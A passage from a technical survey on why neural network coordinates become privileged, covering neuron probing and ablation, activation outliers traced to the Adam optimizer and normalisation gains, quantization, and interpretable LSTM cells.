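The main experiment applied tanh along a rotated set of axes, so that the activation function's axes differed from the coordinate axes. It used small autoencoders trained to reconstruct images. In one with 24 hidden coordinates, the count was close to zero before training, but afterwards it rose and fell in step with the rotated axes. The peaks in some planes held about 90% of the data, while other planes showed almost nothing. In a similar network with 10 hidden coordinates, sweeps between the standard axes and between random directions showed no such pattern.

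The clustering must have come from the learned weights, because the experiment used no activation function before the hidden vector. Otherwise, tanh itself could have pushed the activations towards its axes, since it limits how large each component can get.

However, activations did not always cluster around the privileged directions. Another activation function singled out n + 1 evenly spaced directions in n dimensions. Activations gathered between these directions in small autoencoders and around them in larger ones. The activation function shaped the representation even when the activations did not align with the directions it singled out.

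The method needs a set of candidate directions, and it can miss weaker alignment. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, a vector counts only if at least 81% of its squared length lies along the spotlight direction. A vector with only two active coordinates, equal in size, has a cosine of 0.71 with each of those axes, so it isn't counted for either. Some networks showed a signal only at a lower threshold of about 0.7.

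The paper looks for meaning in the clusters by examining how a few hand-picked neurons respond to each image class. One neuron was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses. It may distinguish sea and sky from woodland, but the paper presents this reading as subjective and preliminary.

### Repeating the measurement in a rotated basis

If many neurons in a layer seem to detect recognisable things, this might only mean that most directions in the layer look interpretable. Earlier work had reported no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* by randomly rotating a layer's activations and counting the interpretable units again.

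Network Dissection used images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of about 1,200 visual concepts. For each unit, it compared the labelled regions with the places where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. The unit's score for a concept was the area where the two overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this score was above 0.04, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

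In a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise places, a random rotation reduced this number by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it by less. The next layer could undo any of these rotations exactly, so the rotated layer held the same information. Its interpretability therefore depended on the axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop in a second network.

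Coordinates can beat a random rotation even if features lie mostly off the axes. So in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) also searched for the best rotation. They studied the hidden vectors of 12 language models, including three Mamba models. For each target, such as a unit in another model or people's ratings of how pleasant a word is, they found the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly, then measured that correlation on new inputs.

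When the targets were units in other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates had the higher correlation for every pair of models, but the best rotation did far better than either. The pattern was the same for grammatical and semantic features. The coordinates were thus consistently better aligned with the features than random directions were, but still poorly aligned with most of them. In a separate test on models at different stages of training, the advantage over random rotations was close to zero at the start and grew during training.

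de Varda and colleagues add that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic. Their test asks whether a coordinate carries more information about a target than a random direction does, and a coordinate can do that for several unrelated targets at once.

### Predicting a concept from the best k neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the probe to k neurons to see how widely a concept is spread across neurons. For example, to probe for French, one records activations on French and other text, ranks the neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two, trains a classifier on the top k, and tests it on new text. Slower methods find the best set of k neurons. The usual score is F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the French text and most of the text it labels French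 is French.

If one neuron predicts the concept nearly as well as 64 do, the concept may have its own neuron. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses this reasoning to compare the neurons of mixture-of-experts models with those of ordinary models. If one neuron predicts the concept badly but several together predict it well, the concept may be in superposition or may be a combination of simpler concepts. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

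Gurnee and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions by probing for 21 compound words, such as "social security". The 50 best neurons in a layer were better predictors than the 50 best random combinations of that layer's neurons, which is evidence that neurons align with features.

Yet these neurons were polysemantic. Many could distinguish a compound word almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words, but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, although none of the three was specific to it.

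A high F1 score can mislead because concepts are usually much rarer in real text than in the probe's dataset. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens in paper titles and on 1% of other tokens. On a dataset with 1,000 of each, it fires 950 times on titles and 10 times on other text, for an F1 of 0.97. But if one token in 1,000 of ordinary text belongs to a title, 100,000 tokens contain 100 title tokens and 99,900 others. The neuron fires 95 times on titles and 999 times on other text, so titles account for only 9% of its activations. In a milder real case, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest.

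### Removing a unit

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Ablation checks whether the network uses a unit by fixing the unit's activation, usually at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond to one class of image matter more. They measured a unit's selectivity as (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. Selectivity is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. It predicted the damage from removing a unit poorly. The correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, where the more selective units tended to matter less.

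Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a unit can lower a network's accuracy on a few classes much more than its overall accuracy. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, the network's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms.

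This result needs a comparison, because the largest of 365 changes will usually look substantial even if the unit has no particular role. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, by rotating the layer, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. For example, removing the diagonal direction from the vector (3, 1) leaves (1, −1). Removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

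Ablation can also miss units that matter, because if two units do the same job, removing either one may not hurt performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem and adds that ablation can show only whether a trained network relies on a selective unit, not whether it needed to learn one. Training methods such as dropout can also change how much any one unit matters.

The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Arora and colleagues used the unit's average, which may be closer than zero to what later layers normally receive. But Morcos and colleagues found that, in their networks, substituting the average did more damage than substituting zero.

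### What a claim about one unit needs

Gurnee and colleagues found a candidate French-detecting neuron in a model with about 12,000 neurons. Because this neuron was the best of many, the fair comparison is with the best of equally many random directions, chosen in the same way, rather than with an average random direction, which would be too easy to beat.

This control can show that the neuron is special, but learning what it represents requires examining its activations, including the weaker ones, on a wide range of text. In gated layers such as SwiGLU, negative activations matter too. One neuron that Arora and colleagues found to be important for verb agreement in Llama had negative activations for plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive activations for what seemed to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A description based only on English text would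 have missed the Spanish and Portuguese pattern.

Finally, removing the neuron should harm the model's predictions on French more than on other text, and more than removing a random direction would. Removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, removing a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

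Even so, Gurnee and colleagues do not consider it proven that the neuron is monosemantic. It also fires on French names in other languages, which may or may not count as detecting French, and it could respond to something too rare to have appeared in any text sampled so far.

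## Per-channel scaling in the forward pass and in the optimizer

Transformers multiply individual coordinates by learned scales in several places. Most of these scales can be folded into a neighbouring weight matrix, so they give no reason to treat any coordinate as special. Yet in trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream, known as outliers, are many times larger than the rest, which would be unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. The optimizer, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, seems to explain much of this.

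### Folding gains, LayerScale and adapters

A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. For a vector x with d coordinates, RMSNorm computes

yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned shift βᵢ at the end.

In most current language models, the normalised vector goes only to the next attention or MLP layer. An attention layer multiplies it by separate query, key and value matrices, each of which can absorb the gains. Absorbing a LayerNorm shift also requires a bias term alongside each matrix that multiplies the vector.

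The original transformer normalised the residual stream itself after each addition, so the scaled vector goes both to the next layer and along the skip connection, which has no weights to absorb the gains. Li and colleagues confirmed numerically that folding the gains into the next layer alone changes the output. The last gain in the network can be folded into the matrix that turns the final hidden vector into a score for each word, but some models also use that matrix as their embedding table, so folding in the gain would change the embeddings too.

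LayerScale, a technique from image transformers, multiplies each coordinate of a layer's output by a learned number before adding the output to the residual stream. Attention and MLP layers both end in a matrix multiplication, so the scale can be folded into that last matrix and its bias.

A scale on the skip connection itself is much harder to remove. Correcting every later matrix that reads or writes the stream isn't enough, because the scale also changes the RMS that the normalisation layers divide by. For example, RMSNorm without gains turns (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45). If we double the first coordinate, it turns (6, 1) into (1.40, 0.23), so the second output coordinate almost halves. The size of this change depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can undo it. A rotation of the stream avoids this problem because it preserves the RMS.

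(IA)³ adapters scale the keys and values in attention layers and the hidden neurons in MLP layers. Keys and values are direct outputs of matrix multiplications, so the weight matrices can absorb their scales. For MLP neurons, the output weights can always absorb the scale, but the input weights can do so only if scaling the activation function's input scales its output by the same factor, which is usually not true of GELU.

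A scale on the queries can be folded into the query matrix, but it can only sometimes be moved to the keys. If the model uses RoPE, the two coordinates of each rotating pair must have the same scale. Li and colleagues tried to move a scale that violated this condition, and even the best-fitting key matrix left an error of 7.6%. In many models, several query heads also share one set of keys, and then the scales must agree across those heads.

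Some models apply RMSNorm to the keys. The gain then comes after the division by the root mean square, so the key matrix cannot absorb it, and RoPE restricts moving it to the queries. *HiFA4* (2026) traces an outlier in the language model Qwen3-8B to such a gain. In the first layer, a gain of about 34 on coordinate 51 raises that coordinate of the keys to about 155.

### What the gains do to the basis

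Li and colleagues claim that LayerNorm gains privilege a basis because they are diagonal, and that the activation function plays no part. For example, if the gains are 2 and 0.5 and we rotate the hidden vector by 45 degrees, the equivalent operation in the new coordinates is the matrix with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25). A normalisation layer stores only one number per coordinate, so it cannot store the off-diagonal 0.75s. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix first removes this problem, since that matrix can hold any numbers and what remains of RMSNorm treats all directions alike.

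So the claim is right about the function the network computes, at least where the gains can be folded away. (LayerNorm's mean subtraction also singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), but this isn't one of the axes and has nothing to do with the gains.) The claim doesn't establish what happens during training, when the gains are still separate parameters. The gradient for γᵢ depends on coordinate i of the normalised vector, so training could treat the axes differently even if the gains are folded away afterwards.

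Learned gains can enlarge a coordinate, as in Qwen3-8B, but the residual stream develops outliers even without them. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of normalisation in transformers with about 130 million parameters. Outliers appeared with all of them, and the version with no learned gains had the highest kurtosis.

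### Why stored coordinates matter for quantization

Outliers first attracted attention as an engineering problem. To save memory and time, developers quantize models, which means rounding weights and activations to a small set of values. A simple 4-bit scheme finds the largest absolute value in a vector, divides it by 7 to get a step size, and rounds every entry to the nearest whole number of steps.

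Suppose a layer receives (0.9, −0.4, 0.6, 35) and has the weights (1, 1, 1, 0.1). Its output should be 4.6. The rounding step is 35/7 = 5, so the first three entries round to zero and the output is 3.5. *OffQ* (2026) explains that an outlier makes the step too coarse for most of the activations.

We can give the outlier its own scale by dividing the fourth activation by 35 and multiplying its weight by 35. This scale is foldable, so the output before rounding is still 4.6. But the largest activation is now 1, the step is 1/7, and the rounded activations (0.86, −0.43, 0.57, 1) give an output of 4.5, which reduces the error from 1.1 to 0.1. However, the weights now range up to 3.5, which makes them harder to round. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) uses this method, known as SmoothQuant, and sets the scales from 4,096 sample sequences.

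Rotations also help, by spreading outliers across coordinates. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a suitable rotation spreads an outlier of 35 evenly, so that it contributes only 35/64, or about 0.55, to the size of each coordinate. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the hidden vectors of LLaMA2-70B without changing its unrounded output. The model can then use 4 bits throughout and keep 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been tuned for. *SmoothRot* (2025) combines rotation with per-channel scales for the most extreme cases, reducing activations of more than 1,000 to less than 0.5. However, *OffQ* describes full 4-bit quantization as unreliable even after rotation.

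Rounding is a per-coordinate operation that breaks rotational symmetry. With one step size for the whole vector, reordering coordinates or flipping their signs commutes with rounding, but a typical rotation does not. Two models that compute the same function can therefore differ a lot after quantization. Rounding also limits folding because, as Li and colleagues point out, merging a high-precision update into quantized weights usually gives values that the format cannot store.

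This work has produced careful records of which coordinates are large, though it doesn't give them a meaning. *QUIK* (2023) reports that some are up to 100 times larger than the others, and cites evidence that each layer has the same outliers on different datasets. This consistency makes it possible to identify the outliers in advance and store them at higher precision, and suggests that they come from training rather than from unusual inputs.

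### Adam as a scale on the gradient

Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter θ. One is the average gradient g, and the other is the average squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients lose weight in the averages, and ε is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes the steps for parameters with small gradients about as large as the steps for parameters with large gradients.

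If two parameters have the gradient g = (3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, plain gradient descent moves them by (−0.3, −0.1). On Adam's first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so each parameter moves by 0.1 against the sign of its gradient, giving (−0.1, −0.1).

Rotating the parameters by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent moves by (−0.14, −0.28), and rotating this step back gives (−0.3, −0.1), the same as before. Adam again moves by (−0.1, −0.1), but rotating this step back gives (−0.14, 0). Although the rotation did not change the loss, Adam no longer updates the second parameter.

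If we rotate the residual stream of a transformer and adjust its weights to match, the network still computes the same function, but Adam trains the two versions differently. Adam therefore privileges the basis in which the weights are stored, even if the architecture has no privileged basis.

Li and colleagues prove which symmetries gradient descent and Adam respect in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Nothing acts on the r coordinates between A and B, so inserting any invertible r × r matrix and its inverse there leaves the function unchanged. Gradient descent commutes only with the orthogonal matrices, a continuous set of rotations and reflections. Adam commutes only with signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip signs. This set is finite, with 2⁸ × 8! = 10,321,920 members when r is 8. Rescaling a coordinate is a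 symmetry of Adam only if one also adjusts the learning rates for that coordinate.

In a numerical check, gradient descent produced the same weights, up to rounding error, from a starting matrix A and from a rotated copy of it, while Adam produced different weights. The theorem covers only LoRA's internal coordinates, but Adam scales each weight's update separately throughout a network, so the rotation argument applies to the residual stream too.

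### Tracing the outliers to Adam

None of this shows that Adam creates outliers. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tried to explain why outliers lie along the axes. Tim Dettmers had earlier reported coordinates up to 20 times larger than any others. If features pointed in random directions, a large feature would contribute only about 1/√1,280, or 2.8%, of its size to each coordinate of a 1,280-dimensional stream.

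One study examined a transformer with 200 million parameters and counted a residual stream coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, with more in later layers.

They first suspected LayerNorm. They replaced it with a version that did not subtract the mean and had a single gain for the whole vector, so that it worked identically in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its kurtosis was similar or higher. This agrees with what He and colleagues later found for normalisation without gains.

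The second suspected cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model, its loss of about 3.02 changed by less than the variation between random seeds.

They then trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and the inverse when it wrote back, so the stream used one basis and all the layers used another. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a basis. Both models learned as well as an ordinary transformer, and both had a residual stream kurtosis of about 3.

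With a shared rotation, the vectors that reached the layers after rotation had tails as heavy as in the ordinary model. The outliers were now aligned with the basis in which the layers compute, so they were no longer visible in the stream. With independent rotations, only a slight effect remained, mostly in early layers. Apparently, one layer can favour its own axes a little, but large outliers arise only when many layers use the same axes.

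This left Adam as the strongest remaining candidate, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. A later experiment tested this by training two copies of a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. One copy used Adam and the other used SGD (stochastic gradient descent) with momentum, which averages recent gradients but still commutes with rotations. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near zero throughout training under SGD.

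SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, so longer training cannot explain Adam's outliers. The result comes from one very small model, but He and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in an image classifier that trained at similar speeds with SGD and Adam.

He and colleagues also kept Adam's scaling but weakened it by increasing ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a weight whose gradients are consistently about 10⁻⁶ moves at almost the full learning rate. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it moves at about a tenth of that rate, while weights with gradients of 10⁻³ are almost unaffected. The larger ε reduced the outliers, as one would expect if Adam causes them by enlarging the steps of weights with small gradients.

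The architecture also matters. He and colleagues built transformers without the usual normalisation layers, using other methods to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, their model's kurtosis stayed below 10, while the ordinary design reached an average of more than 600 across layers. Both models used Adam and reached about the same loss. Their measure compares the typical sizes of coordinates over many tokens, so its values are not directly comparable with the kurtosis of a single vector. They suggest that the most extreme outliers come from the combination of Adam and normalisation.

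### Outliers under newer optimizers

*SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) keeps Adam's scaling but changes the axes. It rotates the gradient of each weight matrix into a basis computed from earlier gradients, applies Adam there and rotates the step back. The basis comes from Shampoo, an older optimizer that rescales whole directions instead of single weights. Since each weight matrix has its own rotation, the layers no longer share one set of favoured axes.

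When He and colleagues switched an ordinary 125-million-parameter transformer from Adam to SOAP, its kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1. Quantizing the Adam model to 8 bits raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.4 to 59.0, while the SOAP model's rose only from 14.8 to 16.4. So scaling along the stored axes, rather than scaling in general, produces most of the outliers in this setting. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for image compression models and proves that per-coordinate optimizers are the worst case for the leading part of kurtosis growth.

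Muon's update has no preferred axes. Muon factors the gradient matrix G, or a running average of it, as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values. It then uses UVᵀ as the direction of the step. If we rotate the layer's output by R, the gradient becomes RG = (RU)ΣVᵀ, and Muon's step becomes RUVᵀ, which is the original step rotated by R.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that Muon alone was not enough to remove the outliers, so they also replaced the separate gains in each normalisation layer with a single one. Because they still trained the embeddings with Adam to save time, they added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread out any large coordinates. With all three changes, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04 after 100 billion tokens, compared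 with 1,818.56 for an ordinary model trained with Adam.

The two models performed about equally well before quantization, averaging 41.4 and 41.5 on ten benchmarks, so a language model can evidently perform as well without outliers. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all quantized to 4 bits, the averages fell to 37.5 and 26.8.

Other results are harder to explain by Adam alone. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) trained models with six optimizers and divided each vector's largest absolute coordinate by its median absolute coordinate. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, even though the basic updates of both commute with rotations. This does not directly contradict the SOAP result, because the models had per-channel gains and the outliers were measured close to the output. But it does show that large coordinates can still appear when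 the optimizer has no favoured axes.

The largest outliers also did not cause the most damage. Vlassis and colleagues took models with the same validation loss and compared them after 4-bit quantization. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 63.9% with Shampoo, 62.5% with a common variant of Adam, and 47.8% with Muon. They explain that the outlier ratio describes a single layer, while rounding errors build up as they spread from layer to layer.

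In fine-tuning, the optimizer seems to matter less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower kurtosis with Adam on two, and almost no difference on the other two. Perhaps fine-tuning is too short to create or remove outliers in a network whose coordinates were already set during pretraining.

### Whether outlier coordinates have a meaning

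A coordinate that is large because of the optimizer might still do something useful. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for a function of outlier coordinates in the last layer of eight language models. They called a coordinate an outlier if its absolute value was in the top 1% of the layer's values for at least half of 50,000 text passages. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates.

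Setting the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing the same number of random coordinates made almost no difference. Without its outliers, the model also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When only the outliers remained, it mostly predicted a few common words, and chose "the" more than 15,000 times.

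The outliers raise the score of "the" by about 5 whether or not "the" is appropriate. When Pythia predicts "States", they raise the score of "the" just as much, but the other 5,084 coordinates outweigh them. Together, the outliers act much like a constant bonus for common words. Part of this bonus comes directly from per-channel parameters, because many of Pythia's outliers coincide with unusually large gains and shifts in the final LayerNorm.

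We can state this meaning, but only for the coordinates as a group, and it concerns the output more than the input. A feature such as French text is present in only some inputs, while these coordinates are large most of the time. Finding one of these coordinates active therefore tells us little about the passage.

The pattern holds in only five of the eight models. Removing the outliers barely affected OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Removing them from Stable LM 12B sharply reduced accuracy, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens instead of more. Macocco and colleagues also note that earlier work on BERT, an older language model, found the opposite effect, where removing large coordinates made common words more frequent.

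Other outliers appear only at particular tokens, such as the first token or a punctuation mark, and can be 1,000 times larger than average. Researchers call them massive activations and link them to attention sinks, which are unimportant tokens that receive much of the attention when a head has nothing useful to do. A very large coordinate raises the RMS, so normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that transformers need outliers for this rescaling during training.

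A strong form of that claim is doubtful, because the model Park and colleagues trained had attention sinks but practically no outliers, and it performed as well as its Adam counterpart. *S2D* (2026) offers a plausible compromise, which is that the dominant directions in a network's weights carry meaning but their extreme size is mostly an artifact of optimization. On this view, looking for the largest coordinates is a poor way to find interpretable ones.

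A 2026 post by Guda instead looks for a privileged direction that depends on the content. If a model is about to predict "Paris", the post takes the vector that the output matrix uses to score "Paris" and describes the residual stream relative to it. This direction was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation between prompts. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle, so these large angles are less striking than they may seem.

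Guda removed the predicted token's direction, found the few remaining directions with the most variation, and scrambled the activations within them while the model generated text. On average the text changed at about the first token, compared with the 23rd for a random subspace. The first subspace was chosen for its high variation, so scrambling it also moves the hidden vector further, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Even if these directions are special, they differ from Adam's axes. The reference direction changes with the predicted token, so researchers can't use it as a fixed coordinate across inputs.

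## Elementwise gates in LSTMs and related recurrent networks

Unlike Adam's per-coordinate scales, which act only during training, the gates of a recurrent network act whenever the network runs. They multiply each coordinate of its memory by a number that depends on the input. Some of the best-known interpretable units come from these networks, which suggests, but does not show, that the gates are responsible.

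### The memory cell and its gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden vector from each step to the next. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, carries two: a memory c, whose coordinates are called cells, and an output h. From the new input xₜ and the previous output hₜ₋₁, it computes three gates and a vector of candidate values g:

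fₜ, iₜ, oₜ = σ(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b), with separate weights for each gate

gₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b), again with its own weights

The sigmoid function σ keeps every gate entry between 0 and 1. The network then updates its memory and its output, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of its old value each cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate the cell adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. Suppose a cell holds 0.5 and the candidate is 1. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.2, the new value is 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65. An output gate of 0.5 then passes on 0.5 × tanh(0.65), or about 0.29.

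The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with a single vector h. Its update gate z moves each coordinate part of the way towards a candidate, and its reset gate r controls how much of the old vector the candidate depends on:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ, where h̃ₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + R(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

### Which cells can be mixed

Suppose an LSTM stored Tc instead of c, for some invertible matrix T. Write Fₜ for the diagonal matrix that holds the forget gate's entries. The update becomes

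Tcₜ = (TFₜT⁻¹)(Tcₜ₋₁) + T(iₜ ⊙ gₜ).

An LSTM can only multiply each cell by its own number, so TFₜT⁻¹ must be a diagonal matrix F′ₜ at every step. This means that TFₜ = F′ₜT, and the entry in row j and column k reads

Tⱼₖfₖ = f′ⱼTⱼₖ.

If Tⱼₖ is nonzero, the new gate j must equal the old gate k. The change of basis T can therefore mix two cells, through two nonzero entries in the same row, only if their forget gates are equal at every step.

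This is stricter than the rule for a gate between two feedforward layers, where a constant ratio between the gate's entries was enough. Suppose one forget gate is always 0.9 and another is always 0.45. In a feedforward network, the next weight matrix could absorb this factor of two. In a recurrent layer, the memory passes through the gates at every step, so the factor doubles each time. The two cells keep 0.81 and 0.20 of their values after two steps, and 0.73 and 0.09 after three.

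If a group of cells shared one forget gate, Fₜ would multiply every cell in the group by the same number. T would then cancel against its inverse, so any invertible mixing of those cells would leave the forget gate's action unchanged.

In a standard LSTM, the forget gate alone would allow each cell to be rescaled, but the two tanh functions prevent this. If an invertible linear map T is applied to the cell state c, the next layer can undo its effect on tanh(c) only if T reorders cells, flips their signs, or both. Flipping a cell's sign means negating the weights that compute its candidate and the weights that read its output, while the gate values stay the same. The same argument applies to the GRU, where 1 − z replaces the forget gate f and the candidate's tanh fixes the scale.

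Permutations and sign flips are therefore the only remaining symmetries, as they are in a plain recurrent network with no gates, hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁). The gates still matter because tanh is almost linear near zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, so if tanh were the only elementwise operation, rotating a group of cells with small values would barely change what the network computes. Forget gates with different values scale the cells by different factors, and so distinguish the cells however small their values are.

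### Holding one value while clearing another

Suppose a network processing text has to store two values: whether the current position is inside a quotation, and how far along the line it is. At a line break, the network should keep the first value and clear the second. If each value has its own cell and the memory is (0.8, 0.4), forget gates of (1, 0) change it to (0.8, 0) in one step.

If the network instead stores the same two variables rotated by 45 degrees, the memory is (0.28, 0.85), and after the line break it should be (0.57, 0.57). The forget gates would have to be 2 and 0.67, but a sigmoid gate cannot exceed 1. The required values also depend on what the memory holds. If the second variable had been 0.2 instead of 0.4, the gates would have to be 1.33 and 0.8. The correct update multiplies the memory by a matrix with 0.5 in every entry, which mixes the cells.

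The network could also get the right answer by adding 0.28 to the first cell and subtracting 0.28 from the second through the input gate, but it would have to compute the old line position from its own output and then cancel it exactly. Giving each variable its own cell is much easier, which is the best theoretical reason to expect gated memory to align with the axes.

Elementwise gating is a reason for an LSTM to use separate cells for variables that it must keep for different lengths of time. If it always stores and clears two variables together, it could spread them across two cells in any mixture, ignoring the effect of tanh. One cell could also serve two purposes that never arise in the same text, which would make it polysemantic.

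### Quote cells and line-length cells

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed until the next line break. Others were active inside quotations, comments, or the condition of an "if" statement, and one rose with the indentation of the code. The cell that was active inside quotations tracked quotations of about 230 characters, though training passed error signals back through only 100 characters.

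Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was saturated, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells added new inputs while keeping most of their earlier value. No forget gate was consistently near zero, and no output gate consistently blocked or passed its cell's value. Many gates in the second and third layers were nearly binary. The first layer's gates mostly stayed at intermediate values in every model, which they could not explain.

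An LSTM cell needs a saturated forget gate for long memory, but 0.9 is a loose threshold for saturation. If the gate stays at 0.9, the cell loses half of its value in about seven steps. The gate has to average 0.99 for the cell to keep even a tenth of its value for 230 steps without rewriting it.

These cells are selected examples. Most cells in such models have no behaviour that people can describe, and informal estimates put the interpretable share at about 5%.

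### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained a simple classifier on its cells to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A single unit with a threshold classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing that unit at 1 during text generation made the model write mostly positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made the reviews mostly negative.

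According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the team noticed the sentiment unit because a classifier with an L1 penalty used surprisingly few of the network's units. The penalty is 64 times larger for a weight vector spread evenly over all 4,096 units than for one of the same length on a single unit, so the search favoured the coordinate axes. This explains how the team found the unit, but not why one coordinate predicts sentiment so well.

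Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the sentiment unit is. When they deleted it and trained a new classifier on the remaining units, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of shorter film reviews it rose slightly. On the shorter reviews, most random sets of 100 units also outperformed the sentiment unit. That comparison favours the larger sets, but they also found a few other single units that performed comparably to the sentiment unit.

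So the network also stores sentiment elsewhere. But these tests measure what a new classifier can extract from the cells, not what the language model uses. The generated reviews are better evidence of what it uses, and they show that the unit affects the model's output.

When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again, a strongly predictive unit reappeared with the opposite sign, as it had in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia. The remaining symmetry allows this because nothing in the architecture distinguishes a cell from its negative.

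### Number units and a syntax unit

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how gates operate. It examines a model with two layers of 650 units each, trained to predict words in Wikipedia. To predict "greet" rather than "greets" after "the boys near the car", the model has to retain the plural number of "boys" while processing the singular noun "car".

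The experiment set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb. Accuracy on the hard cases consistently fell to around chance for only two units: unit 776 when the subject was plural and unit 988 when it was singular.

| Example | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | drop under 10% | drop under 10% |
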